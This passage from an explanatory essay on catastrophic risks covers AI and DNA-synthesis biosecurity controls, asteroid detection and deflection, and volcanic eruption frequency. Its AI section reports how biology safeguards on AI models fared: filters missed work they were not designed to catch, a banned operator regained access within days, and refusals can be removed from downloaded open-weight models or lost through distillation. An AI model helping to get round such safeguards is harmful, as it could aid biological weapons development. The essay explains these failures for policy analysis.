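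Research is harder to stop once it is under way and people's careers depend on it. In July 2026, the United States adopted a policy for stopping high-risk life sciences research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). His examples included dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The policy covers such experiments when the idea came from a computer model. But it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including developing design software, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains.

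### What AI companies can check

AI companies have four main ways to keep their models from helping with dangerous biology:

| Safeguard | What the company does | Whom it mainly stops | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and adds a filter that blocks them | Beginners who ask openly | No help with some harmless work that looks similar |
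| Account monitoring | Looks for worrying patterns across many conversations, and bans accounts | People whose requests look harmless one at a time | Less privacy |
| Vetted access | Gives sensitive abilities only to people whose identity and institution it has checked | People with no credible reason to need them | Paperwork, and possible exclusion of independent researchers |
| Removing training data | Keeps hazardous material out of what the model learns from | Anyone using the model as released | A weaker tool for studying vaccines and treatments |

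Removing training data avoids the need to judge the user. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses known to infect humans. But Chan and colleagues conclude that removing data is not enough alone, citing a later study in which researchers restored a modest part of the model's missing ability. Refusals also need constant testing. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way past ChatGPT's biology safeguards, so that it can fix the weakness.

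Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for biology that could also support weapons development. The safeguards had mixed results:

- In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposal was for gain-of-function research on a virus at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. The company banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days.
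- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filter let it through because the work had a plausible medical use.
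- In the last two cases, researchers designed or redesigned toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The filter mostly didn't intervene, because Anthropic built it to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company banned the accounts for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, as quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Outsiders can't easily check his description because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

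All five cases involve working scientists, so they mainly show how hard it is to judge a trained person's purpose, and show little about how well the filters stop a beginner who wants to kill people. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that a filter can't reliably identify intent, and that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities. Vetting would make it harder for strangers to get help, but a vetted scientist could still be an attacker, and a private company would decide who counts as legitimate.

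US federal law does not require any of this. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that officials consult AI companies about the risks of new models, but that the companies take part voluntarily. The paper also describes a warning from university researchers that developers of specialised biological models often release them without basic safety tests.

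### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Once people can download an open-weight model, its developer can't see what they ask it, ban them, or withdraw the model. They can also change the model in ways that may remove its refusals. Careful testing before release matters much more than for a closed model, because the developer can't reverse a mistake.

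Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmarks that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI put the lag in computer security at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Neither figure measures biology. If the lag in biology is similar, a closed model's safeguards would delay the general release of a dangerous ability by about three to seven months, unless the developers of open-weight models also held it back. The experts who thought safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of AI's added risk assumed that the most advanced models would stay closed.

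Developers can shorten the delay by copying a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic first disclosed unauthorised copying of Claude in February 2026, and has since found further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It reports that its safeguards don't carry over to the copies. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in stopping them, but the loss of safeguards applies to any model copied this way.

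Many specialised tools are already open. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology from 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 advanced ones closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Among the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. The most worrying tools were no harder to get than the others, which suggests that developers had not been basing release decisions on danger.

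A hospital can run an openly released model without sending patient data to a company, and scientists with little money can adapt one to local diseases. A rule that withheld only the most dangerous biological abilities would keep most of these benefits, but developers in competing countries would have to agree on what to withhold.

### Made-to-order DNA and laboratory equipment

To turn a design into something physical, a biologist usually needs synthetic DNA, either from a company or from a benchtop machine. Suppliers can check the order whichever AI model the customer used. In synthesis screening, software compares the ordered sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

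For most customers, this means little more than proving who they are. Researchers who study dangerous diseases face a greater burden because their orders are the ones that trigger alarms, and delaying vaccine research can itself cause deaths.

#### The United States

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that replaces a weaker framework from 2024. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main duties. Suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must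 not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, describes three reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, though some of its terms are vague and university biosafety officers will have far more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it covers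 new machines more fully than those already in laboratories, and that screening is only one of many tools.

Congress could extend the duty to everyone. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to regulate synthesis security. The House has its own bill. Neither has become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter for compulsory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Manufacturers that already screen have a reason to support a mandate, because they compete with others that save money by not screening. One attraction of a screening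 law for AI companies is that the duty would fall on someone else.

#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no EU-wide screening law in force, but the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. The proposal's text, published by the Council of the EU, describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. The act would require screening and reporting for biotechnology products of concern, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BILL. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

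Britain relies on guidance for screening synthetic DNA. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone in the country who supplies or uses synthetic DNA, but doesn't legally require screening. Ministers were considering new legislation in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

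American rules may affect foreign suppliers before their own governments act. A company abroad that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will have to qualify. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that this requirement could spread screening without a treaty. The requirement gives suppliers that don't want those customers no incentive to screen.

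#### How much screening could stop

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these figures applied to orders, and an attacker chose a supplier at random, screening would stop about 72% of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who could easily identify the weak suppliers would choose one of them, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies and disclosures that keep attackers unsure which suppliers are weak.

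NIST has acknowledged that AI may make dangerous DNA orders harder for screening software to recognise. AI developers could help by marking their models' designs. Google DeepMind has built a prototype, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A DNA supplier could then tell where a design came from, but only if the model's developer had adopted the system.

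### Policing and world government

Screening and AI safeguards deal with dangers that people already understand. Bostrom wanted to know what could protect a civilisation from almost any black ball, and he considered four possibilities:

- restricting technological development
- changing people's motives, so that few or none would want to cause devastation
- extremely effective preventive policing
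- effective global governance

He doubts that halting technology or changing people's motives would be enough. A general halt would be enormously costly and hard to enforce, although slowing particular dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is more realistic. Changing motives helps little if even a handful of remaining attackers can succeed. Policing could deal with individuals and small groups, while global governance could stop states from attacking one another or racing to build dangerous weapons.

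To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts a human officer to suspicious behaviour. He considers the protection this would give a reason to build it, but not a conclusive one.

Even very accurate surveillance would put many innocent people under suspicion. Bostrom guesses that about 8,000 people in the world belong to the apocalyptic residual. If AI classified 99% of people correctly, it would flag 7,920 of them, along with about 80 million innocent people. Only about one suspect in 10,000 would be dangerous. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would still leave about 800,000 innocent people under suspicion. Investigating suspicious DNA orders is far more manageable because police start from a small group of people who have tried to buy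 something unusual.

A more basic objection is that enforcing these limits could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable to struggles over succession and to comparison with freer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to be compared with, and constant surveillance would help it find opponents before they could organise.

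A measure can prevent most catastrophes and still increase existential risk, so it matters whether the threshold is any disaster or only a permanent one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that universal surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but bring a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. The chance of some disaster would fall from 10% to about 7%. But if civilisation would recover from nine out of ten devastations, the chance of a permanent catastrophe would rise from 1% to about 5.2%, because the tyranny is permanent by definition.

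One option Bostrom discusses is to develop surveillance that governments could switch on quickly if a "black ball" appeared, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He warns that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to use it. Defenders of the idea can argue that if destroying civilisation became easy enough, there would be no better choice. Nobody has shown that it is that easy, so for now the case for narrow controls overseen by courts and legislatures is stronger.

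### Why states are harder to stop

A lone attacker needs help from others, such as an AI company, a DNA supplier or a laboratory owner, and any of them can refuse. But a state can train its own scientists, make its own DNA and run its own AI models. It also writes the rules and decides which institutions count as legitimate, so a customer check may confirm only that the order comes from a real government laboratory.

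Large programmes can hide their purpose from their own staff. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Asking them about their motives would have revealed very little.

Chan and colleagues expect well-resourced state programmes to gain proportionally less from AI because they are already capable. But a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms, because a state can combine it with skilled staff, private data and advanced equipment.

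Stopping a state from making dangerous things takes treaties, intelligence, sanctions and deterrence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Britain has accused Russia of repeatedly violating it and presented its findings to the treaty's members. Britain has also run its first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering. Better ways to trace a pathogen to its makers could help deter a government, which has territory and a population to lose, but would not deter someone who wants everyone to die. A contagious weapon could also spread back to the country that released it, which gives most governments another reason not to use one.

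### What to do with the time gained

Access controls lose some of their value as technology gets cheaper. If the number of people who could cause a catastrophe would otherwise grow tenfold every T years, a control that stops a share f of them delays the growth by

delay = T × log₁₀(1 / (1 − f))

Suppose T is five years. Stopping 90% of capable people brings the number back to where it was five years earlier. Stopping 99% gains ten years, and stopping 72%, as in the screening example, gains less than three. Once that time has passed, the control still helps, but the remaining risk has risen to what it would have been at the start without the control.

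What people do during the delay can matter more than its length. Take the access formula and suppose that Nqs starts at 0.001 a year and grows tenfold every five years. Compare a control that stops 90% of capable people from the start with a defence that arrives after ten years and makes each attack a hundred times less likely to succeed:

| Measures | Chance of catastrophe in first 10 years | Chance over 20 years |
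|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | Almost 100% |
| Control only | 2% | 89% |
| Defence only | 19% | 35% |
| Control and defence | 2% | 4% |

All the inputs are invented, and access probably wouldn't grow so steadily for 20 years, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A control and a defence work much better together, because a control alone protects people well at first but fails as access grows, and a defence alone arrives too late for the first decade.

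*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* suggests that the developers with the most computing power usually reach a new ability first, which gives them time to warn governments and use the ability for defense before cheaper versions spread. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab for such defensive work, with up to £300 million from government and companies (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, because these would help in a natural pandemic too.

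Controls can slow work on defenses if governments design them badly. A rule that kept both attackers and vaccine researchers from using the best models would gain time, but defenders could do less with it. Vetted access for defenders, quick decisions on delayed DNA orders and enough money for the agencies that test screening systems would make that time more useful.

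## Finding and deflecting asteroids

Asteroids are a natural risk that controls on research, AI models and DNA orders can't reduce. Defence against them starts with telescopes. Astronomers find an object, work out its orbit from repeated sightings, and estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth. If the chance is high enough, governments have to decide whether to push the object off course or move people out of its way.

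### How often asteroids hit

Researchers estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth by multiplying the number of near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's orbit, by the yearly chance that a given one hits. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated 5 million objects over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. That is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year (3 ÷ (5 million × 150)). The paper estimated that about 22,800 real objects are at least 140 metres across, which implies one impact every 11,000 years. This rate is uncertain because it is based on only three hits, and two other recent studies give about one impact every 25,000 years.

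| Diameter | Likely effects | Average time between impacts | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 metres | Severe local damage, enough to devastate a city | 500 to 2,500 years | About 10% |
| 140 metres | Devastation of a region, or possibly no deaths if it falls in the ocean | 11,000 to 25,000 years | About 45% |
| 1 kilometre | Worldwide effects, including cooling from dust | About 600,000 years | About 95% |
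| 10 kilometres | Mass extinction, as with the dinosaurs | Roughly 100 million years | Probably all the asteroids, but few of the comets |

The top and bottom rows are the least certain. For 50 metres, the shorter time is interpolated between the return periods Willis and colleagues give for 30 and 300 metres. The longer time comes from multiplying Nugent and colleagues' chance per object by the roughly 100,000 objects of that size implied by *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth population. The 10-kilometre figure extends the trend in Willis and colleagues' numbers.

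The shares for 140 metres and 1 kilometre come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). It lists 874 known asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 larger than 140 metres, with about 14,000 left. *NEOMOD 3* estimates the total above 1 kilometre at 830, give or take 60, so its central estimate is below NASA's count of known asteroids. Astronomers usually infer size from brightness, and a small, shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one.

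Only asteroids of the two largest sizes could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, and a 1-kilometre asteroid might not kill 10% of humanity. Smaller asteroids matter because they are much more common and could still kill very many people.

### Why finding an asteroid lowers the risk

The rate of one impact every 600,000 years is calculated as if every asteroid's path were unknown. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit and found that it will miss the Earth for the next century, that asteroid adds almost nothing to their estimate of this century's risk.

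About 50 of an estimated 924 asteroids above 1 kilometre are still missing, or 5.4%. If none of the known ones is on a collision course, and the missing ones have similar orbits, the remaining risk is

0.054 / 600,000 = 1 in 11 million per year

Finding the other 50 would remove most of the remaining estimated risk, unless one of them turned out to be heading for Earth. In that case the estimate would jump, but people would have a chance to do something about the asteroid.

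It seems reasonable to assume that undiscovered asteroids have orbits similar to those of known ones. Nugent and colleagues point out that estimates of how often 140-metre objects hit Earth have stayed broadly the same since the 1950s, despite thousands of discoveries. If surveys had been missing a large group on unusual orbits, the estimates would probably have changed more. Astronomers also have to keep checking known asteroids, because small errors in a calculated orbit grow with time and uneven heating by the Sun gives small asteroids a slight push.

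### Better telescopes and software

US law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but NASA is only about halfway to that target. Based on Nugent and colleagues' impact rate, reaching it would cut the chance of an impact by an undiscovered object of this size from about 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 110,000.

Two new observatories should help find asteroids. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find those that reflect little sunlight. NASA has been aiming to launch it in late 2027. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) simulated the telescope's first five years of searching for asteroids that pass close to the Sun. In the simulation,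 the telescope found more than 90% of those a few hundred metres across but only a small share of the 50-metre ones.

Software is already finding asteroids that older methods missed. In 2023 HelioLinc3D, a program written for the Rubin Observatory, discovered an asteroid roughly 180 metres across by linking faint sightings from different nights in another survey's images. At the Zwicky Transient Facility in California, neural networks pick out the streaks that fast-moving asteroids leave in images, which saves people from checking huge numbers of false alarms. AI can only find objects that a telescope has photographed.

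More discoveries will also require more follow-up observations. Small asteroids fade quickly as they move away, often before astronomers have pinned down their orbits. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) warns that follow-up, rather than discovery, could become the limiting factor. Software that searches old images can also help, because an earlier sighting can pin down an orbit immediately. In late 2004, astronomers briefly estimated that the 375-metre asteroid Apophis had an almost 3% chance of hitting the Earth, until they found it in images taken three months before its discovery.

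### How the 2024 YR4 alarm rose and collapsed

A survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Observatories in Arizona, Japan and Australia observed it within hours, and automated systems soon identified a possible impact with Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates observers worldwide, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. It issued its first warning, for 2024 YR4, on 29 January 2025.

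IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) give the following probabilities:

| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The probability rose because better observations narrowed the range of places where the asteroid might be in 2032, and the Earth was still inside that range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asteroid could cross the Earth's orbit anywhere along a line 1 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If the next set shortens it to 200,000 kilometres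 and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall in the estimated impact probability as a well-understood pattern. Nobody should have extrapolated from the rise, because an estimate of 3.1% meant there was about a 3% chance that the figure would eventually climb to 100% and a 97% chance that it would fall to zero.

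*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how a full moon stopped observations from 9 to 15 February. By then the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could track it, and observations from some of the world's largest ended the alert later that month. The asteroid went out of view of ground-based telescopes in March and won't be visible to them again until 2028. If an impact had still been possible, governments might have had to choose between building a spacecraft for a threat that would probably disappear and waiting until 2028, when only four years would be left before the possible impact.

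The asteroid then appeared to have about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. On the scale De Wit and colleagues used, the estimate of the asteroid's position had a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres, and paths that hit the Moon filled a strip 2,630 kilometres wide, starting 8,500 kilometres from the best estimate. A bell curve puts about 4.2% of the probability in that strip. In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced the standard deviation to 720 kilometres. The new best estimate was about 20,000 kilometres, or 28 standard deviations, from the strip, which rules out a hit.

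NASA (2026) stressed that the change reflected a more precise estimate of 2024 YR4's path, not a shift in the path itself. The asteroid is about 60 metres across. It should pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface in 2032 and has no chance of hitting the Earth for at least the next 100 years.

### How a small push becomes a miss

A spacecraft doesn't have to destroy an asteroid or turn it sharply. It can change the asteroid's speed slightly, so that the asteroid reaches the crossing point a little before or after the Earth does. A push along its path also changes how long each orbit takes, so the shift keeps growing. Over several orbits it is roughly

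shift = 3 × change in speed × time

To turn a direct hit into a near miss, a push has to shift the asteroid by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. A push ten years before impact has to change the asteroid's speed by 6.8 millimetres per second, and a push one year before has to be ten times as strong. Planners would want a wider margin, partly because the Earth's gravity pulls in objects that pass close by.

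NASA tested asteroid deflection in 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). Its 580-kilogram spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos, at 6.1 kilometres per second. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the impact shortened this by about 33 minutes. According to Nugent and colleagues, the impact changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second.

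Suppose similar spacecraft hit a lone asteroid of the same size, and each hit changes its speed by the same amount:

| Time between the push and the expected impact | Change in speed needed | DART-like hits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68 mm per second | 26 |
| 5 years | 14 mm per second | 6 |
| 10 years | 6.8 mm per second | 3 |
| 30 years | 2.3 mm per second | 1 |

The one-year row is very rough because the formula works best over several orbits. Each row's time starts when the spacecraft arrives, so it excludes the years people need to build and launch a mission after astronomers discover the asteroid. No spacecraft is ready to launch. The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials warned humanity currently has no way to deflect the thousands of city-threatening asteroids that astronomers have yet to find.

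An asteroid's size matters even more than how early it is hit. An asteroid 1 kilometre wide has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same hit would change its speed by only a 290th as much. One the size of 2024 YR4 has about a 15th of Dimorphos's mass, so a single DART-like hit four years ahead could in principle be more than enough to make it miss the Earth. But the hit might also break the asteroid apart, and some of the pieces could still hit the Earth.

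### What Hera has found

DART moved Dimorphos further than models had predicted. If Dimorphos has a mass of about 4.3 billion kilograms, the spacecraft's momentum alone would have changed its speed by only 0.8 millimetres per second. Most of the additional push came from rock and dust that flew off the surface and drove the asteroid the other way. How much debris flies off depends on what an asteroid is made of and how loosely it holds together, so engineers can't assume that another asteroid would respond the same way.

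ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the two asteroids in late 2026 to examine the result. According to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026), the crater is almost as wide as Dimorphos, and one side of the asteroid looks flattened. The far side appears unaffected. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos but is now tumbling. Hundreds of boulders between the size of a football and a washing machine are moving around the pair.

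Greenwood reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026) that Hera should move closer in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, whose tasks include studying the inside of Dimorphos. A better measurement of Dimorphos's mass would show more precisely how much of the push came from debris. Engineers need this number most for planning another deflection, but they will have it from only one test on one asteroid.

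### Comets give less warning

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to go around the Sun, and some take millions. Astronomers can't list them in advance as they do asteroids, because most are too far away to see until they are already approaching the inner Solar System. Comet Siding Spring, discovered in January 2013, passed within about 140,000 kilometres of Mars in October 2014. If it had been heading for Earth, people would have had 21 months to respond.

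Many comets are also several kilometres wide. A comet 3 kilometres across might have nearly 2,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, even though comets are less dense than asteroids. Deflecting it a year before it was due to hit Earth would take tens of thousands of DART-like hits. A nuclear explosion could give a much stronger push, but nobody has tested one on a comet or an asteroid.

Comets hit the Earth far less often than asteroids. But as surveys find more of the large asteroids, comets make up a growing share of the remaining risk of a very large impact. Better telescopes can add months or years of warning. Beyond that, the main protection is preparation on the ground, including ways to produce food without much sunlight.

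### When evacuation is better

For a small asteroid, evacuating the impact area may be cheaper and more reliable than deflection. An object like 2024 YR4 would cause severe damage only near the impact site, which astronomers could locate more precisely as the asteroid approached. Evacuation doesn't require launching a spacecraft years before anyone knows whether the asteroid will hit. But it leaves buildings and farmland in danger, and a city of 10 million people might be very hard to evacuate.

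Evacuation would not be enough for an asteroid 1 kilometre or more across, because the effects would reach people everywhere. Governments would therefore have good reason to start a deflection mission even at a low probability of impact. At a 3% chance, the mission would probably turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for certainty could use up the years in which a small push would work.

### The deflection dilemma

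In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan, Steven Ostro and Alan Harris were among those who pointed out that asteroid deflection is dual use, because a system able to turn an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle turn one towards it. Asteroids that pass near the Earth are far more common than asteroids that hit it, so someone might have a chance to misuse the system long before anyone needed it for defence. Sagan and Ostro feared that building such systems too early could create a greater danger than the asteroids themselves.

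The low natural risk strengthens the argument against a standing deflection system. If the remaining chance of an impact by an asteroid above 1 kilometre is 1 in 11 million a year, perfect protection would remove only that much risk. The system would do more harm than good if it added a greater yearly chance of a deliberate impact of the same size, and nobody can show that the chance of misuse is below 1 in 11 million a year.

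Misuse seems very unlikely, however. Large asteroids rarely pass close enough, so an attacker might have to wait decades for one. Astronomers in many countries track asteroids and share their data, so they would probably notice an unexplained change in a large asteroid's orbit, and other governments might have years to respond. Very few organisations can run a mission like this, and they need large teams and public money. A government that wanted to threaten its enemies already has faster, more precise weapons. In terms of the access argument, N is tiny and s is low, though cheaper spaceflight could raise N.

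These replies are less reassuring about someone who wants to destroy everyone and is willing to wait. Their strength also depends on the deflection system. DART changed a small asteroid's speed by a few millimetres per second, which leaves little scope for misuse. The far more powerful systems that might stop a comet would be more open to misuse, and if they used nuclear explosives, keeping them ready could also weaken arms control.

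One compromise is to search thoroughly now, test deflection occasionally and in public, and build a powerful system only if astronomers find an object that requires it. Searching has little potential for misuse, and an object found early needs a weaker push. But if astronomers find an object late, especially a comet, there might not be time to build anything to deflect it.

Governments would need agreed rules even if nobody had bad intentions. A push that was too weak could move the impact from one country to another instead of making the asteroid miss the Earth. The country that launched the mission might then have saved its own people by putting another country's in danger. Governments therefore have reason to settle who decides, and who pays for a failure, before a particular asteroid threatens the Earth.

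## Preparing for very large volcanic eruptions

A very large volcanic eruption is much more likely than an asteroid impact that would affect the whole world. Astronomers may find a dangerous asteroid decades before it arrives, in time to push it off course, but nobody can predict a very large eruption that far ahead or stop it. Governments can mainly prepare for the effects.

### How large and how often

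Volcanologists measure the size of an explosive eruption by the mass of material that comes out:

magnitude = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

Each whole step in eruption magnitude means ten times as much erupted mass. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it ejects at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material. That is more than 150 times the mass that Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004, *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth*).

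Definitions by volume can differ because the same mass takes up much more space as loose ash than as solid rock. *Supervolcanic eruption* (Sparks, 2023) uses at least 400 cubic kilometres, which is about the volume of 1,000 billion tonnes of solid rock, while others use 1,000 cubic kilometres. An older scale, the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), runs from 0 to 8 and is based on plume height as well as volume. Its numbers roughly match magnitudes.

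The most careful estimate of how often large eruptions happen comes from Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*. They started with 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years and left out periods in which many eruptions of a given size had probably gone unrecorded. The brackets show 95% ranges, and the last column converts each return period into a chance per century:

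| Magnitude, at least | Erupted mass | Return period | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 billion tonnes | 14 years (11 to 17) | Over 99% |
| 6 | 10 billion tonnes | 110 years (80 to 170) | 60% (44% to 71%) |
| 7 | 100 billion tonnes | 1,200 years (680 to 2,100) | 8% (5% to 14%) |
| 8 | 1,000 billion tonnes | 17,000 years (5,200 to 48,000) | 0.6% (0.2% to 1.9%) |

In 2024, Willis and colleagues gave the US government an estimate of about one super-eruption every 15,000 years, which is well within the range for magnitude 8. None has happened in the last 20,000 years, but Rougier told ZME Science (2017) that this doesn't make one overdue. At his rate, a 20,000-year period has about a 31% chance of passing without one.

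The estimate for magnitude 8 depends partly on eruptions that nobody has found. Geologists had recorded only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 in the past 100,000 years, and the trend from smaller eruptions suggests about three times as many. Rougier and colleagues think several have yet to be identified. But in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010) found that their own trend from smaller eruptions didn't fit the geological evidence above magnitude 8, and suspected that the largest eruptions work differently. If so, the record might contain few super-eruptions because they are rarer than the trend suggests. Mason and colleagues had estimated one every 45,000 to 714,000 years, though they used a 36-million-year record in which erosion and burial have probably hidden many eruptions.

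Estimates also differ for magnitude 7 eruptions. Lara Mani, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, said that ice cores suggest a one in six chance of one in the next hundred years. She and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy used that figure in a 2022 article in *Nature*. It is twice Rougier and colleagues' estimate and just above the top of their range. Part of the difference may come from what each method counts. Ice cores preserve sulphur that fell with the snow, so a smaller eruption that was rich in sulphur can look like a large one. Geological databases have a different bias. Volcanologists tend to round magnitudes to whole numbers, and rounding 6.6 up to 7 makes magnitude 7 eruptions look more common than they are. The ice-core figure may be more useful for assessing the risk to harvests, since sulphur causes most of the cooling.

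### Why sulphur matters more than rock

Most volcanic ash falls out of the air within days or weeks. Sulphur dioxide can have a longer effect if the eruption carries it into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There it forms tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect sunlight into space. No rain washes them out, so they can stay up for a year or more while winds spread them around the world.

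Jehn and colleagues explain that an eruption's effect on the climate depends less on the volume of rock than on the amount of sulphur gas, the volcano's latitude, the season and whether several eruptions happen close together. Mount Agung in Bali ejected about a billion tonnes of material in 1963 and cooled the world by 0.2 to 0.3°C for about a year, according to Inquirer's *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought*. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was 10,000 times bigger. If cooling grew in proportion to mass, Toba would have cooled the world by at least 2,000°C, which is impossible.

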